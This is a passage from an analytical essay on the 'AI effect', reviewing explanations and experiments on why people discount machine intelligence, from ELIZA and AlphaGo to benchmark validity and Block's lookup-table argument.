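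That may be too harsh. People want privacy for their diaries too, without thinking that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later said that he had missed the secretary's need for somewhere to put her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularized the term "ELIZA effect", wrote in 1984 that some users tried to expose the program's limits, but many more avoided questions it couldn't handle. Someone who knows which questions will break a program and avoids them is playing along rather than deluded. The stories about ELIZA probably include both real belief and make-believe, and it is hard to tell from an anecdote which one it describes.

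Bender explains why knowing the rules doesn't help much. Words alone don't convey meaning, so to understand a sentence you have to imagine a mind behind it and work out what the writer was trying to say, given what you think they know and what they expect you to know. People do this automatically, even when a machine produced the text. If she is right, better chatbots should make the ELIZA effect stronger, because fluent text gives readers fewer reminders that nobody wrote it.

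### Intelligence without awareness

Krašovec expects the opposite. He argues that the ELIZA effect was common when machines were weak, and that the AI effect has replaced it as machines have become intelligent. His account begins with neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention because this helps it predict what you and other people will do. The model leaves out the physical mechanism behind attention, and what remains feels like an immaterial presence inside the head, which Graziano's theory identifies as awareness.

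Krašovec then reasons as follows:

1. People know their own intelligence only through awareness, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other.
2. They automatically treat other things as aware, including animals, toys and puppets, because they deal with other people in the same way.
3. With a puppet or ELIZA this is harmless. The audience can enjoy the illusion because they know that the thing isn't intelligent and so can't really be aware.
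4. A machine that behaves intelligently spoils the game. If people admit that it is intelligent, they feel forced to conclude that it is aware, and they are certain that it isn't.
5. They escape the conflict by denying that it is intelligent.

Graziano's theory, as Krašovec reports it, explains only why people see awareness everywhere. Krašovec adds the conflict and the escape from it. People could also resolve the conflict by deciding that intelligence doesn't require awareness, as Krašovec wants them to, or that the machine is aware after all. Google engineer Blake Lemoine decided the machine was aware in 2022, when he claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient.

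Krašovec's main example, AlphaGo, doesn't fit his theory very well. A Go program has no voice or face and doesn't talk about itself, so few people are likely to believe it has feelings. Of the four dismissals he quotes, only Meredith Broussard's was about consciousness. Krašovec would reply that contempt for "mere" computation comes from the same assumption about awareness, but Brooks's explanation accounts for Crawford's remark without any such assumption.

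The historical trend Krašovec describes is partly true by definition. On his definitions, people can make the mistake called the ELIZA effect only about a machine that doesn't behave intelligently, and the mistake called the AI effect only about one that does. As machines behave more intelligently, people have fewer chances to make the first mistake and more chances to make the second, even if nobody's beliefs change. If a woman thought ELIZA understood her in 1966 and thinks ChatGPT understands her today, she might count as an example of the ELIZA effect only in 1966, even though she believes the same thing about both machines.

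The history also doesn't fit Krašovec's claim that the AI effect was relatively rare when AI was weak. He himself quotes McCorduck on the critics of early programs, and Tesler's theorem dates from about 1970. Minsky complained in 1982 that most people thought computers would never really think, and also that films and factory robots had led most people to believe AI was much further along than it was. Apparently people could overestimate what machines did while denying that machines thought.

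Krašovec cites the unanimous scorn for Lemoine as evidence that the ELIZA effect has become rare. But that scorn came from people who comment on AI in public, and ordinary users may think differently. In 2024 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents, most of whom thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some kind of subjective experience. People who used it more often were more inclined to think so. On Krašovec's theory, contact with a capable machine should push people towards denial. The theory also requires people to be certain that machines aren't aware, and most of the respondents weren't.

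One survey can't settle the question. Allowing some possibility that chatbots have experiences is much weaker than believing they do, and people who already think chatbots have feelings may use them more. Without a similar survey from the 1960s, nobody can say whether the ELIZA effect has grown or shrunk, but it clearly hasn't gone away. The simplest reading is that the two effects occur in different people, since Krašovec's AI effect comes from books by critics of AI and the ELIZA effect comes from users.

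### Protecting a profession

Krašovec hopes that people will overcome the AI effect by reflecting on it, as they did with earlier denials of intelligence in animals, women and people who weren't white. This comparison weakens his theory, because the men who denied that women were intelligent never doubted that women were conscious. They had no illusion of awareness to keep under control, but they did have their own position to protect.

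In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe science to separate it from its competitors. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted public support for science. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he stressed that science was practical and based on observation. When he compared it with engineering, he stressed that science was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Both descriptions were reasonable enough, but he chose between them according to which rival he wanted to exclude.

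A profession could treat machines the same way. If this is why people discount what machines do, professionals should be hardest on machines in their own field. A translator might be impressed by AlphaGo and scornful of machine translation, while a professional Go player might feel the reverse. Professionals should also change their reasons as the machines improve, always citing something current machines lack.

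Translators have an obvious motive for saying that a machine doesn't understand the text it translates. Bender reports that after ChatGPT appeared, many began losing work, and clients offered them jobs correcting machine translations, which pay less than translating from scratch but aren't correspondingly easier. That motive doesn't make their claim false, though, and translators see more of the machine's mistakes than anyone else does, so they may well be right.

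Mathematicians are a difficult case for this explanation, since many of them responded to AI's proofs with wonder even though proving theorems is the most prestigious part of their job. But some of those mathematicians are moving to AI companies, where it is in their interest to credit AI's achievements.

AI researchers have also done boundary-work. According to Bender, John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" for their 1956 Dartmouth project to unite a diverse set of problems, appeal to a funder, and separate their project from cybernetics, the related work of Norbert Wiener and his colleagues. Thirty years later, many researchers no longer wanted to be associated with artificial intelligence.

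### Changing the name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in 2006 that people stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common enough. Prospect had listed many such technologies in 2002. Neural networks checked for fraud at nine of the ten largest US credit-card companies, software sorted mail by reading handwritten postcodes, and fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with vague categories, controlled washing machines. All of this had once belonged to AI research, and hardly anybody had noticed.

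*If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT master's thesis by Phillips (1999), gives a less flattering account than Bostrom's remark, which makes it sound as if success removes the label. Phillips interviewed more than twenty people involved with the AI companies of the 1980s. Many of these companies sold expert systems, which apply a set of rules to the facts of a case, much as a specialist would. MYCIN, a well-known early example from Stanford, recommended antibiotics about as accurately as physicians did.

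Most of the companies did badly. They wrote their software in Lisp, a programming language popular with academics but not used by corporate computer departments, so customers struggled to connect it to their other systems. The software also needed a lot of customizing. Very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into use. Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenues averaged about $400 million. The press turned against the industry, and people began to talk of an "AI winter", a period when AI gets little funding.

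In the early 1990s most financiers avoided AI companies. Firms that used the technology sold it as knowledge management or named it after the customer's problem. In 1986 Patrick Winston, who had run MIT's AI laboratory, and three others founded Ascent Technology, which schedules airport gates. The company took no venture capital, and Phillips suspects that Winston's connection to the lab put investors off.

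Phillips took her title from her interviewees' remark that they would no longer even call a successful program AI. She presents the remark as a sign of how many companies had failed. People in the industry had come to associate "AI" with disappointing products, so nobody wanted the label on a product that worked. That reluctance has very little to do with anyone's idea of intelligence. Some of the new names were also better salesmanship, because the companies had spent too much time telling customers about AI and too little telling them which problems it would solve.

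The label "AI" was starting to recover by the late 1990s. *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, Winston's summary of a September 1997 briefing for executives, announced that "AI is back" and cited speakers from Microsoft, Netscape, General Electric and Disney who had described products that used it. But Winston had a laboratory to promote, and five years later Prospect was still describing AI as an abandoned term. Since about 2015, companies have applied the label to all kinds of ordinary software, including kinds that were no longer called AI.

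This is a serious objection to Bostrom's version. If usefulness and familiarity remove the label, common software shouldn't be getting it back. But you would expect that to happen if people choose the label for its effect on investors and customers. Bender cites an estimate that global investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, and AI companies received 64% of the money that went to US startups in the first half of 2025. Companies had a financial reason to avoid the label in 1992, but now they have one to use it, even for products that aren't AI. Bender adds that a single label lets companies use the impression that chatbots make on people to sell unrelated products. Investment totals don't show how many products changed their names, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

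### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

Relabelling is the explanation with the best evidence, because companies and researchers leave records of what they called their work. But relabelling can't explain why someone would call AlphaGo AI and also deny that it is intelligent.

You could easily test Brooks's explanation by showing people STUDENT's answers, explaining the tricks to half of them, and asking everyone how intelligent the program is. Brooks and Minsky offered observations and arguments instead, and Weizenbaum's anecdotes about ELIZA count against the explanation. Crawford's remark about AlphaGo fits it, but can't confirm it without a record of what she thought beforehand.

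Krašovec's account is conjecture, and the survey of ChatGPT users counts against one of its premises. To test it properly, you would ask the same people whether intelligence requires awareness, whether a given machine is aware, and whether it is intelligent. He predicts that people who think intelligence requires awareness and that the machine lacks it will be the most likely to deny that it is intelligent. But that conclusion also follows logically from those two beliefs, so the researcher would still have to show that people reached it to escape an uncomfortable conflict.

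Gieryn documented boundary-work among scientists, but its role in the AI effect is also conjecture until someone compares how professionals judge machines in their own field with how they judge machines in other fields. Psychologists have run experiments on a related idea, that AI threatens people's sense of what makes humans special.

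## Does news of AI progress change what the public counts as human or intelligent?

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began their experiments at Stanford after hearing how people talked about AlphaGo, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023). Santoro said that people "often seemed defensive" and that the conversation kept turning to what AlphaGo couldn't yet do.

Santoro and Monin explained this with social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to and define those groups by contrast with others. When another group catches up on something they were proud of, they can protect the contrast by deciding that something else matters more. For example, students at a school whose football team starts losing may begin to value its music program more. Santoro and Monin suspected that AI had become this kind of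 rival to humanity.

They tested the idea in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. First they drew up a list of twenty human attributes, which Simmons gives in full:

- Ten were "shared" with AI: logic, language, communication, memory, calculation, following rules, making forecasts, telling faces apart, and picking up sounds and temperatures.
- Ten were "distinctive" to humans: love, happiness, desires, beliefs, morality, spirituality, humor, personality, relationships and culture.

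Humor, morality and love were also on Turing's list, so these have been popular places to draw the line for at least seventy years.

To check the split, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of the twenty attributes. The respondents rated humans higher on all of them, even doing computations, which is odd because pocket calculators do those better than people. But the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

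In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable traits of trees. They then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. The people who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the people who had read about trees did.

The other three studies addressed more mundane explanations. Thinking of any nonhuman thing as humanlike might have the same effect. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and obliged them, which psychologists call a demand effect. The last study used no article, and mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect. Monin told Simmons that every mention of AI advances produced the same "bump" in the distinctive attributes.

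The studies had thousands of participants, so even a very small increase in ratings would be statistically significant. The size of the studies is a reason to believe the effect exists, but not that it is large. Participants gave their ratings right after reading, and nobody checked whether they felt the same a month later.

Santoro and Monin note in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Monin thinks the effect is probably much bigger now, because people hear about AI all the time. It could also be smaller, since someone who has already read a hundred articles about AI may not be moved by another.

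### Logic kept its place

Santoro and Monin had also wrongly predicted that the attributes humans share with AI would lose importance. People who read about AI rated logic and language as no less essential to being human than people who read about trees did.

These participants gave more weight to other attributes without giving less to the abilities machines had mastered. That fits poorly with the popular story about moving goalposts, in which people protect their pride by deciding that whatever machines can do never mattered. Simmons writes that people's sense of human nature "narrowed", but nothing dropped off the list. In their summary, Santoro and Monin compare the effect to calculators making mental algebra irrelevant to "demonstrating true intelligence", but their data don't show logic losing importance in that way.

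They named their finding the "AI Effect", which is confusing because Tesler described something different. They found redefinition without the loss of status that Tesler's theorem would lead you to expect.

You could still argue that logic lost standing. Suppose a man rates logic and love both at 5 out of 7, reads about AI, and then rates logic at 5 and love at 6. Logic keeps its score but drops from a tie for first to second, which is a demotion if what people care about is the ranking.

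The question was also about being human, not being intelligent. Someone can think logic is essential to humans and still deny that AlphaGo has any. Hofstadter's "so what?" about Deep Blue was about what chess programs reveal about the mind, which a survey on the essence of humanity wouldn't have picked up. So the experiments are good evidence about redefinition but only weak evidence against discounting.

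### An experiment with the opposite result

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports three later experiments in China, with 920 people, that found what Santoro and Monin had expected to find. It divides the mind into agency, the capacity to think and act, and experience, the capacity to feel.

In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated how essential seven abilities, including planning and communication, were for humans. The average rating was 4.65 out of 7 in the ChatGPT group, 5.20 in the Roomba group and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. In the second experiment, with 350 people, ratings for agency were again lower after reading about ChatGPT, but ratings for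 feelings did not change.

In the Stanford study, feeling became more important without thinking becoming less so. In the Chinese study, thinking lost importance, but feeling did not gain any. The Chinese researchers suggest that the Stanford list of shared attributes included many things machines have long been able to do, such as detecting sounds, whose importance was already low and could not fall much further. They also note that both groups in their second experiment read about robots, so both may already have valued feelings highly. The second explanation is plausible, but the first is less convincing because the Stanford list also included logic and language.

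A simpler explanation is that the Chinese researchers asked a different question. Their scale ran from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". Someone who has just read that ChatGPT is good at planning might move planning towards the robots' end because robots evidently need it, while still thinking it as important for people as before. The scale can't distinguish that view from a belief that planning has become less important for people. Even the ChatGPT group stayed on the human side of the midpoint.

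In the third experiment, all 330 participants read about advances in robots. Half of them then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency. The other half read that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different from ours. This is the standard argument for discounting a machine's achievement, and Kate Crawford used it against AlphaGo. The result was modest, but the second group felt less threatened and rated agency as more essential to humans than the first group did.

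This is what you would expect if discounting and redefinition are alternatives. People who have heard that the machine isn't really thinking can still regard thinking as a human speciality. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034), it was measured on the same ambiguous scale, and all the participants were Chinese. The paper cites one other experiment, by Cha and colleagues in 2020, which found, like the Stanford study, that the threatened abilities kept their importance.

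### Robots that dance

People can fall back on love and personality as uniquely human traits only as long as machines don't seem to have them. Kim and McGill (2024) concluded in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when machines do seem to have them, people start to see less humanity in each other.

Kim and McGill call this process assimilation. Reminding people of a politician caught in a scandal makes them trust politicians in general less, because that politician becomes part of their picture of the group. Kim and McGill think a machine that seems to have a mind can affect people's picture of humans in the same way. People still credit the machine with much less of a mind than a person has, so including it lowers their view of humans.

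In one study, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Both groups read the same description of it. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also slightly more willing to replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house workers in tiny capsule rooms, and make warehouse staff wear tracking wristbands. Support was low in both groups, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale after the dancing and 2.64 after the parkour.

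Later studies used choices with real money. In one, 280 people read about AI that was either good or bad at understanding emotions. They then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a fully mature human. Those who read about emotionally skilled AI rated AI at 41 and the stranger at 78, compared with 27 and 83 in the other group. Both groups then read about bad working conditions at Amazon and chose whether they would like an Amazon or Costco gift card if they won a draw. In the group that had read about emotionally skilled AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% in the other group.

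In another study, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service. When it adapted to callers' emotions, 37% gave their 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the human staff, compared with 50% when it only summarized customers' details.

An AI's intelligence alone didn't have this effect. Kim and McGill told 651 people about an AI therapist, an AI that diagnosed illnesses, or a program that summarized survey answers. People credited the diagnostic AI with more ability to think than the survey program, but only the AI therapist changed how they saw other people. If this is right, news about sympathetic chatbots might make people think less of other people, but news about AI progress in Go or mathematics shouldn't.

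The effect also reversed when the robot was obviously unlike a person. In a study of 451 people, half read that Atlas could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Participants rated humans on a scale where higher scores mean more dehumanized. With the ordinary Atlas, people who saw it dance rated humans as less human than people who saw it do parkour did (3.32 against 2.99). With the X-ray version, those who saw the dance rated humans as more human (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill think X-ray vision reminded people that robots and humans are different kinds of thing, so they contrasted the two instead of seeing them as more alike. The reversal is also evidence against the idea that people were simply feeling inferior, because a more powerful robot should then have led them to dehumanize humans more.

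None of the five studies included people who had seen no machine, so it is uncertain which group's views changed. In the gift card study, the article about unemotional AI said that it lacked "intrinsic human empathy and intuition", which implicitly praises humans. That article may have raised readers' opinion of strangers while the other had no effect. Kim and McGill registered their plans before collecting data, which makes the results more trustworthy. But several results only narrowly reached statistical significance, so other researchers should repeat the studies.

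The Stanford results and these can both be true, because Santoro and Monin asked what makes someone human, while Kim and McGill asked how much of it people have. Someone could read about a sympathetic chatbot, decide that love matters most to being human, and then see less love in a call centre worker.

The theories behind them do disagree about the future. Social identity theory predicts that people will insist more on the differences as machines become more humanlike. Kim and McGill's account predicts that people will see less difference, even if nobody feels threatened. They measured threat in one study, and accounting for it didn't change the result. But they allow that robots with realistic skin and hair might still provoke the defensive reaction.

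People who talk to a chatbot every day for a year might respond differently from people who watch one video. A trial described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* is meant to test this. The researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot use, follow them over several months, and look for changes in how they see and treat other people. The project runs until December 2026.

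### Pictures by machines

Experiments on art come closer to testing Rodney Brooks's idea that people stop being impressed once they know how something works, because these experiments vary what people believe about where a work came from. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which people who believed that AI had made an artwork felt less awe and, as a result, less empathy for the people it depicted. An earlier study on music found that listeners like a piece less when they think an AI composed it.

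Liking a picture is different from thinking it took intelligence to make, so this is not necessarily the AI effect. People also pay far less for a perfect forgery than for the original, without thinking the forger was unintelligent. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a theoretical paper, connects the value people place on art to the belief that something of the artist passes into the work through brush or chisel. On this account, people can value AI art too, provided they regard the AI as a tool and the person who prompted it as the artist. Who they credit can change even when the picture and the software stay the same.

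*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. This protects the belief in human creativity in a different way, because people don't have to think less of a machine if they credit its best work to someone else. Belief in human uniqueness could last a long time this way without anyone changing the standard, since people never notice that a machine has met it.

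These experiments also tell people *who* made something, whereas Brooks was talking about *how*, so they don't test his explanation.

### Do people think machines are intelligent?

Surveys provide more evidence about whether people think AI is conscious than about whether they think it is intelligent. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers what AI researchers and the public believe about AI consciousness, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) covers public attitudes to sentient machines. Most people in Colombatto and Fleming's survey allowed that ChatGPT might have some kind of experience, but an encyclopedia article, *AI anthropomorphism*, cites other research in which the public considers AI consciousness fairly unlikely. These findings are consistent, because someone who puts the chance at 5% thinks AI consciousness is possible but unlikely.

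None of this settles what people think about intelligence, because they can judge it separately from consciousness. Many would say a computer can do algebra but isn't conscious. The closest the same article comes to an answer is its finding that people generally see AI as warm and competent. Competent doesn't quite mean intelligent, but people who call AI competent don't sound much like the critics McCorduck described.

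To test whether the public discounts an ability once a machine has it, a pollster could ask people now whether running a company takes intelligence, then ask the same people again if a machine ever does it well.

### A penny doubled 64 times

People could also underrate AI without changing their standards, if they are bad at imagining fast growth. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to extend an exponential curve as if it were closer to a straight line. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue an exponentially growing series, and the guesses were much too low. In 2009 Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman showed that the bias affects household finances, because people who have it underestimate what a loan costs and how much savings will grow.

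Suppose something measures 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years. Someone who assumes it will keep growing by 4 a year, as it did in the last year, will expect it to reach 24 four years later. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 128, more than five times that estimate.

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner reported two experiments with several hundred Americans, described in the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. They concluded that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate AI, and that people reject unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. Nathan Meikle attributes the second finding to motivated reasoning. Most people don't want machines to be smarter than they are, he says, so they think it won't happen.

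Meikle illustrates the bias by asking whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. He puts the penny at more than $184 billion, but it comes to about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much, which suggests that exponential growth is hard to picture even for people who study the bias.

The puzzle specifies that the penny's value doubles, so anyone who guesses low has made an arithmetic mistake. But we can't call a low guess about AI in twenty years a mistake without assuming how fast AI will improve. Meikle does assume this, saying that AI has been progressing exponentially "in tandem with computing speed".

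Someone can believe that computers will get a thousand times faster and still doubt that this will make them as intelligent as people. That doubt may be motivated reasoning or a reasonable opinion about what speed can do, depending on the person's reasons. So the finding about people who reject the implications of their own growth rates looks better, because they seem to contradict themselves, but it doesn't show by itself that their reasoning is motivated.

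Other writers don't run experiments. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand the exponential function. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness" and gives as an example a University of Pennsylvania preprint that questioned a forecast of steady exponential progress.

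The preprint appears to be *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and argued that growth had already begun to slow. The researchers may well be wrong about the curve. But they also fitted an exponential curve, so they weren't blind to that possibility, and calling their view a bias doesn't address their argument.

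*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that professional forecasters in 2021 underestimated how fast AI would improve on two benchmarks. This doesn't prove exponential growth bias, because they might have misjudged how much money companies would spend or how much one new technique would help. Benchmark scores also can't keep doubling for long, because they stop at 100%.

A proper test would ask the same people to estimate how a savings account grows, which has an agreed right answer, and to forecast some measure of AI that researchers could check a few years later. If the people who did worst on the savings question also made the lowest forecasts, and AI then beat those forecasts, exponential growth bias would be a good explanation. If people who were excellent at compound interest made equally low forecasts, the problem would lie in their beliefs about AI.

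## When is it right to raise the standard after a machine has met it?

Whether it is fair to raise the standard after a machine has met it depends on whether anyone has found something wrong with the old test. Doctors who learn that poppy seeds can cause a positive drug test are right to trust positive results less, including old ones. Critics can likewise ask more of a machine if they learn that it could have passed a test of intelligence without being intelligent. If they have found no such flaw, raising the standard is like changing the rules of the high jump after an athlete has cleared the bar.

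### Why chess stopped working as a test

The *construct validity* of a test is how well it measures what its designers intended. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalizing the idea. Psychologists needed it for things they couldn't verify directly, such as personality. You can check one thermometer against another, but you can only infer someone's reasoning from what they do.

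The argument for using chess to test machines went roughly like this:

1. To play chess very well, people need abilities such as planning and learning, which they can also use for many other things.
2. Among people, therefore, excellent chess is a sign of general ability.
3. This machine plays excellent chess.
4. Therefore it has general ability.

The conclusion follows only if machines cannot play excellent chess without general ability. All the evidence that chess requires general ability came from people, who have much the same kind of brain. Deep Blue instead used high-speed search, which no human player can do.

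Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls it a logical fallacy to infer a machine's method from its success. The fallacy is called affirming the consequent. For example, rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained. As logic this is right, but a wet street is still decent evidence of rain if nobody nearby owns a hose. How good the evidence is depends on how likely the other explanations are:

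odds after the win = odds before the win × (chance of winning with general ability ÷ chance of winning without it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all machines with general ability could beat the world chess champion, but only one in a hundred machines without it could. A win would multiply the odds that a machine has general ability by 50. Then engineers discover that fast search is enough to win, so half of the machines without general ability can win too. A win now leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no longer evidence of general ability.

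Deep Blue's win in 1997 publicly showed that winning at chess is poor evidence of general ability in a machine built for the game. This could give people a good reason, which they lacked in 1979, to stop using chess as a test. But the win didn't show that people play chess without using their intelligence.

The field's working definition of AI makes this likely to keep happening. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, quotes Minsky's description of AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Engineers who follow this definition only have to get the task done. Their machines often succeed, he writes, "without featuring intelligence", and people then stop considering the task an AI problem. On his account, the AI effect is often an accurate judgement about the machine.

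Unlike Deep Blue, the team that built it could move on to a different problem. Hernández-Orallo thinks you could even say that the team beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer, but that goes too far, since nobody on the team could have beaten him without it. He recommends measuring specialized systems by how well they do their task, and general systems by what they can learn. He also thinks it would be unfair to deny that some systems, especially ones that learn, show some intelligent behaviour.

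### Tests with hopeful names

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes several mistakes that lead people to choose bad tests. One is to assume that whatever is hard for people must be hard for machines. People recognize their mothers without trying, but recognizing a face, like Minsky's example of listening, takes a lot of processing that they don't notice. They have to concentrate to play chess, so chess looks like the greater intellectual achievement.

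Another mistake is to treat any improvement as progress towards general intelligence, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison fits Deep Blue, whose search methods didn't lead to today's chatbots. But other improvements may not be dead ends, and you usually can't tell until somebody has developed them further.

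Mitchell also objects to naming benchmarks after the abilities researchers hope they measure. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. By 2021, machines had beaten people on benchmarks with names such as "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and journalists reported that computers read better than humans. But Mitchell says many of these benchmarks let machines use shortcuts, statistical patterns in the questions that give away the answers. So a critic who said in 2021 that such a machine couldn't really read wasn't changing what "reading" meant.

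Researchers can check for this problem by comparing benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should rank AI models in a similar order, and tests of different abilities should rank them differently. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that psychologists call these checks convergent and discriminant validity. Psychologists also check content validity, which is whether the questions cover all the important parts of the ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the rankings from 56 benchmarks. Researchers use accuracy on one of them, BBQ, to measure bias, but its rankings match those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks, so it may be measuring reasoning.

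Bad tests seem to be common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review in which more than half of the benchmarks either used a contested definition of the ability they were testing or didn't define it. For slightly under half, the developers gave no evidence or argument that the benchmark measured the right thing. So when a critic dismisses a benchmark after a machine does well on it, the critic may well be right. If so, the benchmark was also bad when machines were failing it, and critics who cited those failures as evidence should withdraw that evidence too.

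### Skill and learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave a more general reason for not being impressed by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how well it turns its existing knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Skill is only the output of this process. With unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at any number of tasks and still be unable to cope with a new one.

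AlphaGo, for example, played millions of games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would finish about 110,000. On Chollet's definition, AlphaGo could be the better player while its human opponent was more intelligent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people are born with abilities shaped by evolution and AlphaGo wasn't. Chollet would therefore compare systems that start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of experience. The same question applies to language models, which train on far more text than anyone could read.

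Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning doesn't capture everything people mean by the word. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary notion reduces to it. Someone who took twice as long as their classmates to learn physics, and now understands it better, isn't obviously less intelligent than they are. If a machine needed a million times as much practice but could then handle any problem you gave it, many people would call it intelligent, though expensive to train.

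Chollet raised his objection after Deep Blue and AlphaGo had already won, but three years before ChatGPT was released. The same standard can look like an excuse when a critic applies it to a machine that came before it, and still be a fair challenge to one that came later.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme argument for revising the standard. He imagined programmers with unlimited time writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and storing them all in a machine. Each time a person typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with everything the two had typed so far, and print the next line. It would pass any one-hour test of conversation just by looking up replies. The programmers would have already done whatever thinking went into those replies.

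In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defines psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent. Block points out elsewhere that we already describe ordinary actions this way. The same series of movements might count as throwing if it has one mental cause, and as a dance to get the ants off if it has another.

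Nobody could build this machine. Even if you could choose from only 1,000 remarks each time, a conversation with 20 turns would need 1,000²⁰ stored branches, or 10⁶⁰, which is far more than there are atoms in the Earth. This doesn't affect Block's point, which is about what intelligence is, but it matters for judging real machines. If a machine of ordinary size can keep up a long conversation on unfamiliar subjects, it can't be doing so just by looking up whole conversations.

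Not everyone accepts that judging a machine's intelligence requires examining how it works inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's use of language itself shows that it lacks intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that how a system passes a Turing test is irrelevant to the judge, who sees only the answers. He says we don't examine how people's neurons fire to decide whether they are intelligent, so we shouldn't require a similar examination for machines.

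But we judge people's intelligence without examining their neurons because we already know a lot about people, including that nobody has memorized 10⁶⁰ conversations. If a student gives a brilliant answer and the examiner then learns that the student had seen the questions, the examiner reconsiders, although the answer hasn't changed. So people do apply Block's principle to each other when they have a reason to suspect something unusual, though not merely because someone's brain might work a little differently from theirs.

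### When the critics are unfair

Critics of machines often assume that a machine's solution can't be general because people solve the problem differently. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) calls this mechanistic chauvinism. A machine that has learned a method for adding any two numbers can add, even if no person would use that method, whereas one that has memorized a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on sums that aren't in the table. The same difference separates Block's machine, which looks up stored replies, from a machine that uses a general method unfamiliar to people.

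They describe a second bias, auxiliary oversight, which is assuming that a machine that fails a test must lack the ability. Psychologists don't assume this about people. A student might know the subject and fail because of nerves, just as another might pass by cheating. AI researchers readily consider that a machine might pass a test without having the ability, but seldom that it might have the ability and still fail.

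In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Hu and Frank found that models may also do worse when you ask them which of two sentences is better English than when you compare the probabilities they assign to the sentences. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from using it, and many fluent speakers can't explain a grammatical rule.

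A dispute about analogies is a harder case. Webb and colleagues gave language models puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. The models did at least as well as the average person. Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which those models did badly unless they could run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

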